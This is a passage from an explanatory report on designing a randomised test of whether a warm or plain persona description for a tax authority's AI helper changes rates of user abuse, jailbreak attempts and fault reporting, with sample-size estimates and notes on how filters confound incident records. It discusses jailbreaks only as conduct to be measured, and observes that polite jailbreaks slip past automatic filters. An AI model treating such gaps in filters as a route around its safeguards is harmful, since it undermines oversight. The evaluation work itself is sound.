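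The authority should separately measure the share of users who abuse the helper, the share who try to jailbreak it, and, among users who encounter a known fault, the share who report it. A single safety score could hide the fact that a description reduced insults but also made people less likely to report faults. The people who classify the messages should not know which description each user saw. They should also read a random sample of messages that the automatic filters passed, since polite jailbreaks are easy to miss.

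Such a test needs many people, because most users never attack. Cercas Curry and Rieser searched customer conversations for keywords and found abuse in about 5% of them. They cite earlier research on other systems that reported 11% and 30%. Shao and colleagues found rudeness in only 0.9% of conversations with Claude. The table shows how many users would need to see each description to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table's rates are illustrative.

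| Conduct | Rate with plain description | Rate with warm description | Users needed per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, where it is common | 5% | 4% | About 6,700 |
| Abuse, where it is rare | 1% | 0.8% | About 35,000 |
| Jailbreak attempts, reduced by a fifth | 0.5% | 0.4% | About 70,000 |
| Jailbreak attempts, halved | 0.5% | 0.25% | About 9,400 |

The travel-bot experiment that compared warm and cold descriptions had 140 participants, far too few to detect differences of this kind even if the task had tempted people to misbehave. A national tax authority or a large AI company could recruit enough users in days or weeks, but it should run the test for longer because a warm introduction may have less effect once people know the system.

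Even a test of this size could not show whether a description prevents serious breaches. If 0.5% of 70,000 users attacked the system, there would be 350 attackers. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.35, so most such tests would record no successes with either description.

Incident records can mislead providers about a persona's effect because they also reflect how well the system is defended. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on the number of recorded incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to how hard security teams work to stop it. Similarly, a company that changed its chatbot's persona and improved its filters in the same month might credit the persona for a fall in incidents that the filters caused. A randomised test that compares users at the same time also avoids this mistake, because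 both groups face the same filters.

The authority should decide before the test what each result would change. If the warm description halved abuse, the authority could move some moderators to other work. If one description produced more fault reports, the authority could adopt that wording. Neither result would justify removing the check on who can see a taxpayer's records.
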